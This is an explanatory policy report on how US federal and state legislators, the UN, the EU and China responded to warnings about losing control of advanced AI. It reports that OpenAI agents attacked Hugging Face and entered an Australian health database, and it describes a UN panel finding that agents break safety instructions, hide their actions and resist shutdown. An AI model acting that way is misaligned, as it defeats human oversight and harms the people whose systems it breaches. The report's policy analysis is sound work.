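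Trump's September posts nevertheless described something his government had done. In June 2026, it temporarily banned an advanced Anthropic model, and Trump signed an order setting up voluntary tests of frontier models and early government access to them.

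## What have legislators done with the warnings?

Members of the US Congress asked witnesses about superintelligence in 2025 and were drafting detailed bills on it by 2026, but Congress has passed no law on frontier models. California, New York and Illinois have each passed one. The state laws mainly require companies to publish safety plans and report accidents, while several of the federal bills would let officials stop a dangerous model.

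### Members start asking about superintelligence

In June 2025 the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI. *Washington is waking up to AGI*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, collects the most striking remarks. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, told the witness Mark Beall that his testimony made clear that superintelligence was "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". Dusty Johnson, a Republican from South Dakota, said he suspected the hearing had "scared the hell out of" many committee members.

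Tokuda also asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, and whether any country's mistake, including America's, could produce an independent AI that every government would have to deal with. A month earlier, Vance had described Chinese AI only as something that might enslave Americans. If China could also lose control of its AI, it has its own reasons to be careful, and an agreement with the United States looks less naive. Seth Moulton, a Democrat from Massachusetts, proposed one modelled on the Geneva Conventions.

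Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about automated AI research, the step on which the timetable in *AI 2027* depends, though none of the remarks that Transformer quotes mentions the scenario. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, announced a bill that would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to people. The goal is reasonable, but no developer yet knows how to guarantee that a system meets it.

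Asking questions at a hearing requires very little of a politician, and that same week the Senate was still considering a ban on state AI laws. At least one member later went further. By September 2026, Moran was co-sponsoring a bill with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, that would require AI companies to build in a "kill switch" operated by a human. Such a switch would help with a model that runs only on its maker's computers, but would do little about one that had already copied itself elsewhere.

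In Britain, the two House of Lords debates that followed ControlAI's briefings have not led to a binding law on frontier models.

### A bill to test models before release

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September. The bill would create a testing program in the Energy Department, which already runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. The program would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's executive order.

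Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains how the program would work. The department would have 90 days to start testing. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request. Testers would try to break the models' safeguards and estimate the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control and "scheming behavior". Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

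Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, described the bill as requiring government approval before release. Biometric Update's account suggests a weaker requirement, that developers take part in the tests but not that they pass them. That fits Hawley's stated aim that Congress and the public "be better informed about potential risks". The bill would also require the department to draw up options for government control, including "potential nationalization", if the tests suggested that superintelligence was likely to arise.

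*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), an assessment from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff wrote *The Problem*, welcomed the bill as a step toward preventing "catastrophic and existential risks" and found only a few small issues. Daniel Ho of Stanford University has argued that testing before release is important but insufficient, because some problems appear only once people use a model. He also wants developers to report accidents, but the bill has no standing system for that.

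The 2026 attack on Hugging Face exposed another gap. OpenAI's models carried it out before any release, so a rule that applies when a company puts its model on the market would have come too late. The penalty would also hurt less now. A developer who ignored the program would pay at least $1 million a day, which Biometric Update judged high enough to hurt even the largest companies. At Anthropic's September 2026 revenue, a year of minimum fines would be about 0.6% of sales.

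The hacking gave the bill's sponsors a new argument. That month they asked congressional leaders for a vote, writing that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubt about the threat (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Axios). The bill had been waiting for almost a year, and Congress has still not passed it.

### Bernie Sanders and the case for a ban

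Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, does not think testing is enough. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting construction of new data centers until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The first finding in the Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), is that experts and industry leaders have warned of "catastrophic consequences". Sanders' office quotes the executives at length in its announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Demis Hassabis had said he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too, and Dario Amodei had said much the same about slowing down.

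A data center is hard to hide, so inspectors could enforce this rule more easily than most. But companies could keep training models in the data centers they already have, or build new ones abroad. The bill tries to address building abroad by restricting exports of advanced chips to countries without AI safety laws.

On 3 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban developing superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. It would also direct the government to seek international agreements to prevent anyone else from building superintelligence, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office. MeriTalk reported that the regulator would be a new cabinet-level agency. The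 OECD's machine-written summary, *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026), gives the maximum penalty as 20 years in prison.

Given those penalties, the definition of superintelligence matters a great deal. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, has two alternative tests. One covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Forecasters normally use "superintelligence" to mean something far more capable. A prosecutor could plausibly argue that the wording covers models already on sale, since these write most of the code at the companies that make them and have solved famous problems in mathematics. The summary also leaves unclear whether the comparison is with an average person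 or an expert.

The other test, which covers systems able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", is closer to what the forecasters fear. Common Dreams reports that the bill would also prohibit systems that can subvert a shutdown command. But a developer may discover such an ability only after training the model, when the banned system already exists. A ban would therefore have to rely on earlier warning signs.

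Despite these problems, the bill follows one of the warnings more literally than rival proposals do. A licensing system depends on officials being able to tell a safe superintelligence from a dangerous one. Hubinger admitted that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, and if developers have no plan, a regulator is unlikely to know what to approve. The usual objection to the bill is that China would continue development. Sanders's answer depends on the international agreements, and although an American law can require a president to seek them, other countries would still have to agree.

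Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how much support the bill would get, but suggested that Sanders saw an audience for much more aggressive policy. Newsweek reported that in a Senate speech in early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again demanded a pause and a ban.

### The FRONTIER Act and the price of a federal law

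Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried to find terms that both parties could accept. In June 2026 they published the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft covering oversight of frontier models, cybersecurity, education, fraud and much else. In return for federal rules, it would have preempted, or overridden, some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the preemption clause could override state laws on frontier models.

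That clause lost the draft many of its likely supporters. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so much state law. He also found it remarkable that, since Anthropic announced Mythos in April, officials who had spent months dismissing the security risks of AI had begun discussing them.

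Obernolte and Trahan took the part about frontier models out of the draft and introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, noted that they had needed only seven weeks, which is fast for Congress on any subject. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, developers above the familiar threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have to disclose risks, report incidents and submit to outside audits, and the government could suspend a dangerous model. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that liked the bill, said the act would still take precedence over new state laws on those subjects but would mostly leave the states free to regulate how people use AI.

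The auditors would be private. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes this model, argued in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that nobody can write perfect rules for a technology that changes so quickly. He wants independent verifiers to compete and to be held accountable for real-world results. Competition might well produce better tests than a government department would, but it might also reward the most lenient verifiers, especially if developers choose who checks them. Much of the model's success therefore depends on whether verifiers are actually held accountable for their mistakes.

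Other members wrote narrower bills. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have the government's AI testing center track how far AI systems can develop their successors without people. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the bill's sponsors say it "responds directly" to "Pacing the Frontier", the July letter from AI company employees. Few bills have so clear a link to a particular warning. But the letter asked for international tools to slow AI development, and the bill would only measure its speed.

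Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven had cleared committee during the summer but none had reached the House floor. Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that the House would not act before the election, and told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation".

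### Three stronger bills

On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than a dozen other groups wrote to the Senate's leaders that the most advanced systems posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They demanded that the government, rather than the companies, set binding safety standards, that independent evaluators test the models, and that federal law leave states free to go further.

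Senator Adam Schiff of California had written three days earlier, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), that he had been hearing about "the existential threat to humankind for years" from people in his state's AI industry. He wondered whether everyone in Congress had been listening too, and compared the situation to social media, which Congress had left to regulate itself. On 3 December he introduced the MONITOR Act.

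Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had released the text of their SAFE AI Act the day before, Targeted News Service reported. Jacobs and Beyer are Democrats, and Maloy, from Utah, is the only Republican who formally backs any of the three bills. Trahan has meanwhile revised the FRONTIER Act and is still talking to Obernolte, but his name isn't on the new version.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in Transformer, compares the three bills. All of them would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

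| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Trahan | Schiff | Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer |
| Who tests the models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main condition for release | No binding federal standards, but the government can block a model | Government approval | Federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary can block a model |
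| Limits on the pace of development | No | No | Yes |

Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would have to wait for government approval before releasing a model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does case by case. But a release licence does nothing about accidents during development, such as the attack on Hugging Face. The SAFE AI Act deals with these better, because government evaluators would test a model before the company began using it internally.

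The SAFE AI Act also comes closest to addressing the forecasts. The regulator could limit how fast a company's models improve or the resources it uses to develop them, and could require "meaningful human oversight" of the work. Hashim and colleagues conclude that officials could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Forecasters expect that research to drive the intelligence explosion, so an effective limit on it would slow the whole sequence of events they predict. The limit would be hard to enforce, because someone would have to decide whether a researcher who approves an AI's experiments hundreds at a time is still overseeing them.

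Developers would also be liable when their models harm outsiders in ways the developers didn't intend. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital would not have to show that anyone at the company intended the break-in. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent accidents that regulators haven't anticipated, but it does much less to deter them from risking human extinction, because no one could sue afterward.

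The sponsors gave different reasons for the bill in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Beyer cited recent incidents and a "growing chorus of warnings from experts", Jacobs pointed to models that break out of tests and hack other companies, and Maloy said developers should "show they've done their homework". None of the three mentioned extinction, and a Republican who considers it far-fetched could support the bill for Maloy's reason alone.

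Its main weakness is the timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill passed, which would be July 2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027. The delay is partly justified, because a new regulator needs time to hire people and design tests, and it might approve a dangerous model if it rushed the tests. But if the AI Futures Project is right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, the limits on automated research would take effect too late.

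### What the states have made law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the controversy over the vetoed bill was one reason legislators in California, New York and Michigan turned from liability toward transparency. Their new bills required developers to publish how they assess and reduce risks and how they protect their models from theft.

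SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. Anthropic was earning that much about every eight minutes in September 2026, so bad publicity is probably a greater deterrent than the fine.

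New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and its fines were ten times as high. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law before she signed it that December.

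Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires safety frameworks and incident reports. California and New York mostly rely on a company's own account of whether it follows its framework, but Illinois will be the first state to require an independent audit, every year from 2028.

These laws owe something to the catastrophe warnings. California's legislators listed loss of control in their findings, alongside hacking and biological attacks. They defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The causes covered by the law include a model evading the control of its developer or user. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the state laws also count some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape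 controls as critical safety incidents. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft left those cases out. The legislators did not adopt any forecaster's date or probability.

Legislators have also done little to prevent a catastrophe. Under SB 53, a company decides which risks are acceptable. The state can punish it for breaking its own rules or hiding an accident, but no official can order it to stop training a model. Defenders of this approach argue that regulators do not yet know what to require and will learn from disclosure. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, groups the three laws together because they share a core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of an emerging consensus on publishing frameworks. Agreement on disclosure came easily partly because most large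 developers had already promised at the Seoul summit to publish such frameworks.

### Why the states moved first

Democrats controlled the governor's office and both legislative chambers in all three states. Republicans held Congress in 2025 and 2026, under a president who opposed most AI regulation. The Senate also needs 60 votes to pass most legislation, so a minority of senators can block a bill that the majority supports.

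Party control cannot be the whole explanation. Democrats held the White House and the Senate in 2023 and 2024 and passed no law on frontier models, and a Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047. Not all Republicans have been opposed, either. Hawley, Moran, Obernolte and Maloy have all sponsored or cosponsored bills. Hashim and colleagues find that the shift since the summer has been in both how detailed the bills are and how willing legislators are to leave state laws alone.

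The AI industry has fought regulation by funding advertising and a political action committee. Transformer reported that in June 2025 the American Edge Project, a group that Meta funds, said it would spend at least $1 million on advertising in support of the ban on state AI laws. That August, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political action committee with more than $100 million to spend on elections. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* describes how two champions of AI safety then announced campaigns for the US House: Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act. Leading the Future named Bores as its first target.

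The ban on state laws failed in the Senate despite the money spent on advertising for it. Companies also disagree with each other, and by September 2026 Schiff was pleased that the largest ones were "clamoring for regulation". Many members sincerely fear losing to China or driving away investment, so lobbying does not explain every delay.

The threat of a federal override pressured states to write modest, similar laws, because a patchwork of different rules is the strongest argument for replacing them all. In Congress, the override became the main subject of bargaining. Companies and the White House wanted a single national standard, while safety groups refused to give up existing state laws for federal ones that might be weaker. Obernolte and Trahan's draft ran into that disagreement.

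The December bills let states keep setting their own rules. This removes the safety groups' main objection, but it also removes what many companies and Republicans hoped to gain from a federal law, which Obernolte's absence from the revised FRONTIER Act may reflect. Maloy, however, praised the SAFE AI Act for leaving room for "Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own", and Republicans who care about states' rights could find that more attractive than a national standard.

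### Voters and the November midterms

Polls suggest that a slowdown would be popular. Hashim and colleagues report that voters in Transformer's own poll, published in December 2026, want the next president to back one. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll had a similar result. Both organizations take a close interest in AI risk. More importantly, someone who tells a pollster that AI should slow down may still choose a candidate because of prices or immigration, and politicians usually respond to what changes votes.

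Candidates did win votes on AI in 2026, though mostly by opposing data centers. Sanders's data center bill would satisfy both opponents of data centers and people who fear extinction from AI, at least for a while. A licensing system for frontier models would not address data center opponents' concerns about electricity bills.

Because Democrats won the election, from January 2027 they will choose the committee chairs, call the hearings and issue the subpoenas, and Speaker Johnson will no longer be able to keep AI bills off the House floor. Before the election, Lieu privately proposed that a Democratic House create a bipartisan select committee on AI. All current bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January, so the drafts published in December are mainly preparation for the next Congress.

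Even after the victory, Democrats cannot make law alone. They need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Support from Republicans such as Maloy is therefore more valuable than another Democratic sponsor, and bills that members can defend without mentioning extinction have a better chance.

In essays for Transformer's series on the 2028 presidential election, Moran argued that Republicans should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast, while Trahan told Democrats they could not wait until then. A bill could pass sooner if attached to legislation Congress must pass anyway. The obvious candidate is the annual defense authorization act, since Trump would find it hard to veto and Congress has used it for AI before. The act for 2026 included rules on how the military and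 intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

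## How have the UN, Europe and China responded?

Most governments outside the United States have been more willing than Trump to treat loss of control as a real danger. But the companies at the center of the warnings are mostly American, so a foreign government can more easily restrict what they sell in its market than what they build in the United States. The European Union has a binding law on frontier models. The United Nations has a scientific panel but no enforcement power, and China has begun to discuss human survival in a Communist Party journal.

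### The UN panel and its brief

The UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, seven weeks after the extinction statement. Britain called the meeting, and the invited speakers included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Secretary-General António Guterres supported creating a new UN body and mentioned two possible models: the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors into nuclear plants, and the IPCC, which reviews research and reports to governments. The body the UN eventually created is much closer to the IPCC.

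An advisory board appointed by Guterres recommended a scientific panel in 2024 (Common Dreams, 2026), and the General Assembly created it on 26 August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all regions. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. In its first assessment, in July 2026, the panel found "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions" and noted that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down, according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet.

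On 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that three conditions had occurred together in a real system that summer: a goal its makers did not intend, enough skill to pursue that goal, and surroundings that left it free to do so. Researchers had expected people to lose control of an AI system under those conditions, he said.

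The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Thematic Brief on AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* defines loss of control as any case in which people can't reliably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. The loss need not be permanent or worldwide. The brief discusses "severe" loss of control separately and doesn't estimate its probability or timing. Borenstein reported that the brief warned of a "slight but real potential" of catastrophic and irreversible harm, but "slight" implies a low probability, and the panel gave no estimate.

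The panel is much more confident about how the danger could arise. It found that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done, and that stopping this one incident does not guarantee that people will keep control of more capable agents. These findings are a firmer basis for concern than a personal probability such as Hubinger's, because other researchers can examine the same records. But they are less useful to a minister deciding how much economic growth to give up for safety, who would want to know whether the risk is nearer 1% or 10%.

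The panel made no recommendations either, though it reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage dangerous systems, for example through incident reports and outside scrutiny. The IPCC also avoids telling governments what to do, which helps it keep the cooperation of states that disagree about policy.

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the panel turned a failure of corporate oversight into a technical mystery. They think the focus on abstract risks draws attention away from legal liability, which governments already know how to use. They also question why the panel chose this case first and how openly it works. The panel accepts part of the criticism, since it names neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. But a company can be careless about containing an agent and also unable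 to explain why the agent tried to get out. Governments could use liability to punish the carelessness without waiting for anyone to solve alignment, but that would not explain the agent's behavior.

### Guterres and "responsible pacing"

Guterres went further than the scientists. Shortly before the General Assembly opened, he called runaway AI one of "three existential threats", along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In his farewell address on 22 September, he asked governments to "advance the conditions for the responsible pacing of AI" and to add safeguards. He also said killer robots must have no place in the future.

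AI company employees had also used the word "pacing" in their July letter. Like them, Guterres asked for the ability to control the speed of development without proposing a particular speed. A secretary-general cannot impose one, but he can draw governments' attention to a subject. AI now has plenty of their attention. In the Assembly's debate, 128 of the 194 statements mentioned it, while only five had done so four years earlier. The count includes leaders who wanted better access to AI, and Trump, who rejected international control of it, so it does not measure how many governments were alarmed.

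### The Security Council hears from the companies

On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. France convened the meeting as the Council's president that month. The French government argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security because it makes expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain. Nineteen months earlier, France had hosted the Paris summit whose closing statement left out catastrophic harm.

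*UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes the four invited speakers' proposals. Shang and Tan's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026), also from Xinhua, and Borenstein and Peltz's *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be* (2026) cover the governments.

| Speaker | Position |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, UN panel | A common definition of AI incidents, shared reporting, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
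| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and secure channels for reporting threats |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, ways to verify commitments, and common tests for loss of control |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Compulsory sharing of full records of what AI agents did, and more open-source AI |
| Jean-Noël Barrot, France | Joint rules within the UN, with development kept in step with people's ability to control it |
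| Ed Miliband, Britain | A single set of global safety standards |
| Fu Cong, China | More cooperation, with equal attention to development and safety |
| Alexander Lepkin, Russia | National controls, with talks between governments based on consensus |
| Michael Kratsios, United States | No pause and no new global governance |

Amodei told the Council that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Miliband, the British foreign secretary, replied that governments could not ignore such warnings from AI's own developers "because they are right".

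Bengio was more critical. He told the ambassadors that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solutions. He also rejected the companies' claim that competition traps them in a race: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can" (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). The claim has some force, because any one company that stopped would probably fall behind. But it is weaker when the heads of the leading companies are all calling for a slowdown in the same month, because they could at least try to agree on one. Competition law may make that risky, but governments could change the law.

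Delangue, whose company the agents had attacked, gave the most sceptical speech of the four. He warned that science-fiction imagery and describing AI in human terms could increase public fear, and that such stories should not drive decisions. He said the greatest danger was unequal access to powerful AI, between attackers and defenders and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) adds that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model in its defense because comparable American tools were more restricted. Strict safeguards can therefore hinder defenders. But attackers can also use open models, developers cannot recall them, and Hugging Face's business depends on sharing them.

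### What the Council could impose

In principle, the Security Council could do more than any other international body. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it can declare a threat to peace and then order every member state to act. It used that power in 2004, when Resolution 1540 required all states to pass laws barring terrorists and other private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution on AI could require states to license large training runs or report serious incidents.

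Such a resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, France or Britain. Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the meeting that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". At a summit in New Delhi in February, he had said, "we totally reject global governance of AI." The United States was therefore almost certain to veto any binding limit. Russia wants each state to set its own controls, so it might well have vetoed one too.

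The veto does not apply to a decision to hold a meeting, so France could raise the subject even if the United States objected. But the session was a briefing, and no report of it mentions a resolution or a joint statement. No country has a veto in the General Assembly, which made it easier to create the scientific panel there, but the Assembly cannot order states to regulate companies. Even a binding Security Council resolution would have depended on states to enforce it, especially the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

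The United States and China reached a narrower agreement that week, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported that they decided to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits for November. The channel does not limit what either country builds, but it could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, because a government under attack by an AI agent needs to know whether a foreign state sent it. Participants in RAND's exercises recommended opposite responses to China depending on the answer.

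The problem has already occurred. On the day the Council met, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government health statistics database in June. Australia and the United States are allies, so the disclosure did not cause a military crisis. If an American agent entered a Chinese ministry's database, the new channel would be useful only if officials reported embarrassing accidents.

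### European leaders and European law

At the General Assembly, President Emmanuel Macron of France told leaders not to wait for AI's consequences and emphasized protecting children and young people. President Alexander Stubb of Finland called AI "the most consequential technology in the history of mankind". He said countries could compete, cooperate or slow down, and he preferred cooperation. The last two options overlap more than he suggested, because a slowdown that included rival countries would require cooperation.

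Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told business leaders that he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards". He plans to make AI the main focus when Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. The G20 includes the United States and China, but it works by consensus and cannot bind its members. Burnham may get members to agree on a text if he asks for little, as Sunak did at Bletchley.

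Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission president, had read out the extinction statement in 2023. In a May 2025 speech on the EU budget, she said officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 but now expected it in 2026. She used this forecast to argue for a more flexible budget, not for stricter safety rules. Dozens of scientists later called the claim hype and asked her to withdraw it. It looks less rash after a year in which AI solved famous problems in mathematics.

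The EU's AI Act has done more than these speeches. One part covers high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers. Another part, which has applied since August 2025, covers general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws. The developer must then test the model, protect it from theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

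EU negotiators added the category of systemic risk to the AI Act late in 2023, after the extinction statement. The Act's introductory text lists problems of control and alignment among these risks, in the same words as the Bletchley Declaration. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice from July 2025, which lists loss of control as one of four risks to assess. These passages are good evidence that the warnings shaped binding European law, although the warnings did not start it.

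Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue, or order a model off the European market. At Anthropic's September revenue, the maximum would be close to $2 billion a year, compared with $1 million per violation in California. But the Act mainly applies to models that companies offer in Europe. It gives the Commission much less control over a model that an American company is still testing or using only for its own research, which is when forecasters expect the intelligence explosion to begin.

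In July 2026 the EU delayed the other part of the law, the duties for high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Most had been due to apply in August 2026.

The postponement fits poorly with European calls for urgency two months later, but it left the duties on systemic risk unchanged. The delay most affects people whom a biased hiring or lending program might treat unfairly. Britain had made a similar choice in 2025, when its AI institute stopped working on bias but kept working on catastrophic risks. In both cases, officials gave less attention to present harms without adding any rules on extinction, so rivalry between the two concerns explains little. Companies' complaints about cost and complexity are a more likely explanation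 for the European delay.

### How *AI 2027* reached China

Euronews' *Enter the hoax buster* (2026) contrasted Trump's dismissal of AI fears with European and Chinese calls for guardrails. Chinese readers, however, had often encountered *AI 2027*, the best-known account of those fears, with its politics removed. In the original, Chinese spies steal an American model, a national champion called DeepCent lags behind, and a Chinese AI betrays the Communist Party's interests.

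The scenario's website remained accessible in China after its release in April 2025, but Chinese accounts of it were less complete. An article carried by the mainstream outlets Sina Finance and The Paper included a timeline that omitted every event involving China. Someone posted Kokotajlo and Alexander's interview with Dwarkesh Patel to the video site Bilibili with Chinese subtitles, but left out the sections on misalignment and the race with China. One of the most faithful summaries covered both endings and even mentioned Taiwan. Its writer called it science fiction, and the summary had 24 views two weeks after the scenario came out.

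It is unclear who made these cuts. Writers and editors probably censored themselves to protect their accounts, since the authorities left the original alone and usually target material that could mobilize many people. Few of the posts found a large audience, but a discussion on the question-and-answer site Zhihu had more than 155,000 views. One participant took the forecast more seriously because of Kokotajlo's earlier predictions. Others dismissed it as half science fiction, suspected that it was meant to influence American policy, or resented China's role as the antagonist.

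The cuts changed the argument as well as the politics. In the scenario, each country keeps going because it fears the other will win. Without China, machines still surpass people, but the story loses its main explanation for why nobody stops them and its reason for the two governments to negotiate.

### From "controllable" AI to human survival

In April 2025, Chinese President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the party's senior leadership, that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. He called for early-warning and emergency-response systems, and for AI that was safe, reliable and controllable. In July, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for AI cooperation. In September, Chinese regulators published a revised safety framework that made preventing loss of control one of its principles.

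In Chinese politics, "controllable" can mean that an AI system obeys its operators or that it does not produce anything the party forbids. Xi said during his September 2026 visit to Washington that AI must develop under human control. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) contrasts this statement with Trump's dismissals. Xi may have meant what Bengio means by control, but the phrase alone does not prove it.

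The first of two more specific statements came on November 3, 2026, when China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The life cycle could include training and internal testing, which the European and American laws cover only thinly. China already has binding rules on algorithms, training data and the labeling of AI-generated content, but they deal mainly with information. It is unclear from the agency's promise whether the new rules will deal with loss of control.

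The other statement, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), appeared in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

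*Qiushi* matters because the party's Central Committee publishes it and uses it to explain official thinking. It regularly carries Xi's speeches, and its editors are unlikely to print a warning about human survival that the leadership considers absurd. Officials also read it to learn which ideas they can safely discuss. A Chinese scientist who wants money for alignment research, or a diplomat who wants to discuss the risk of extinction with the Americans, can now cite a party journal.

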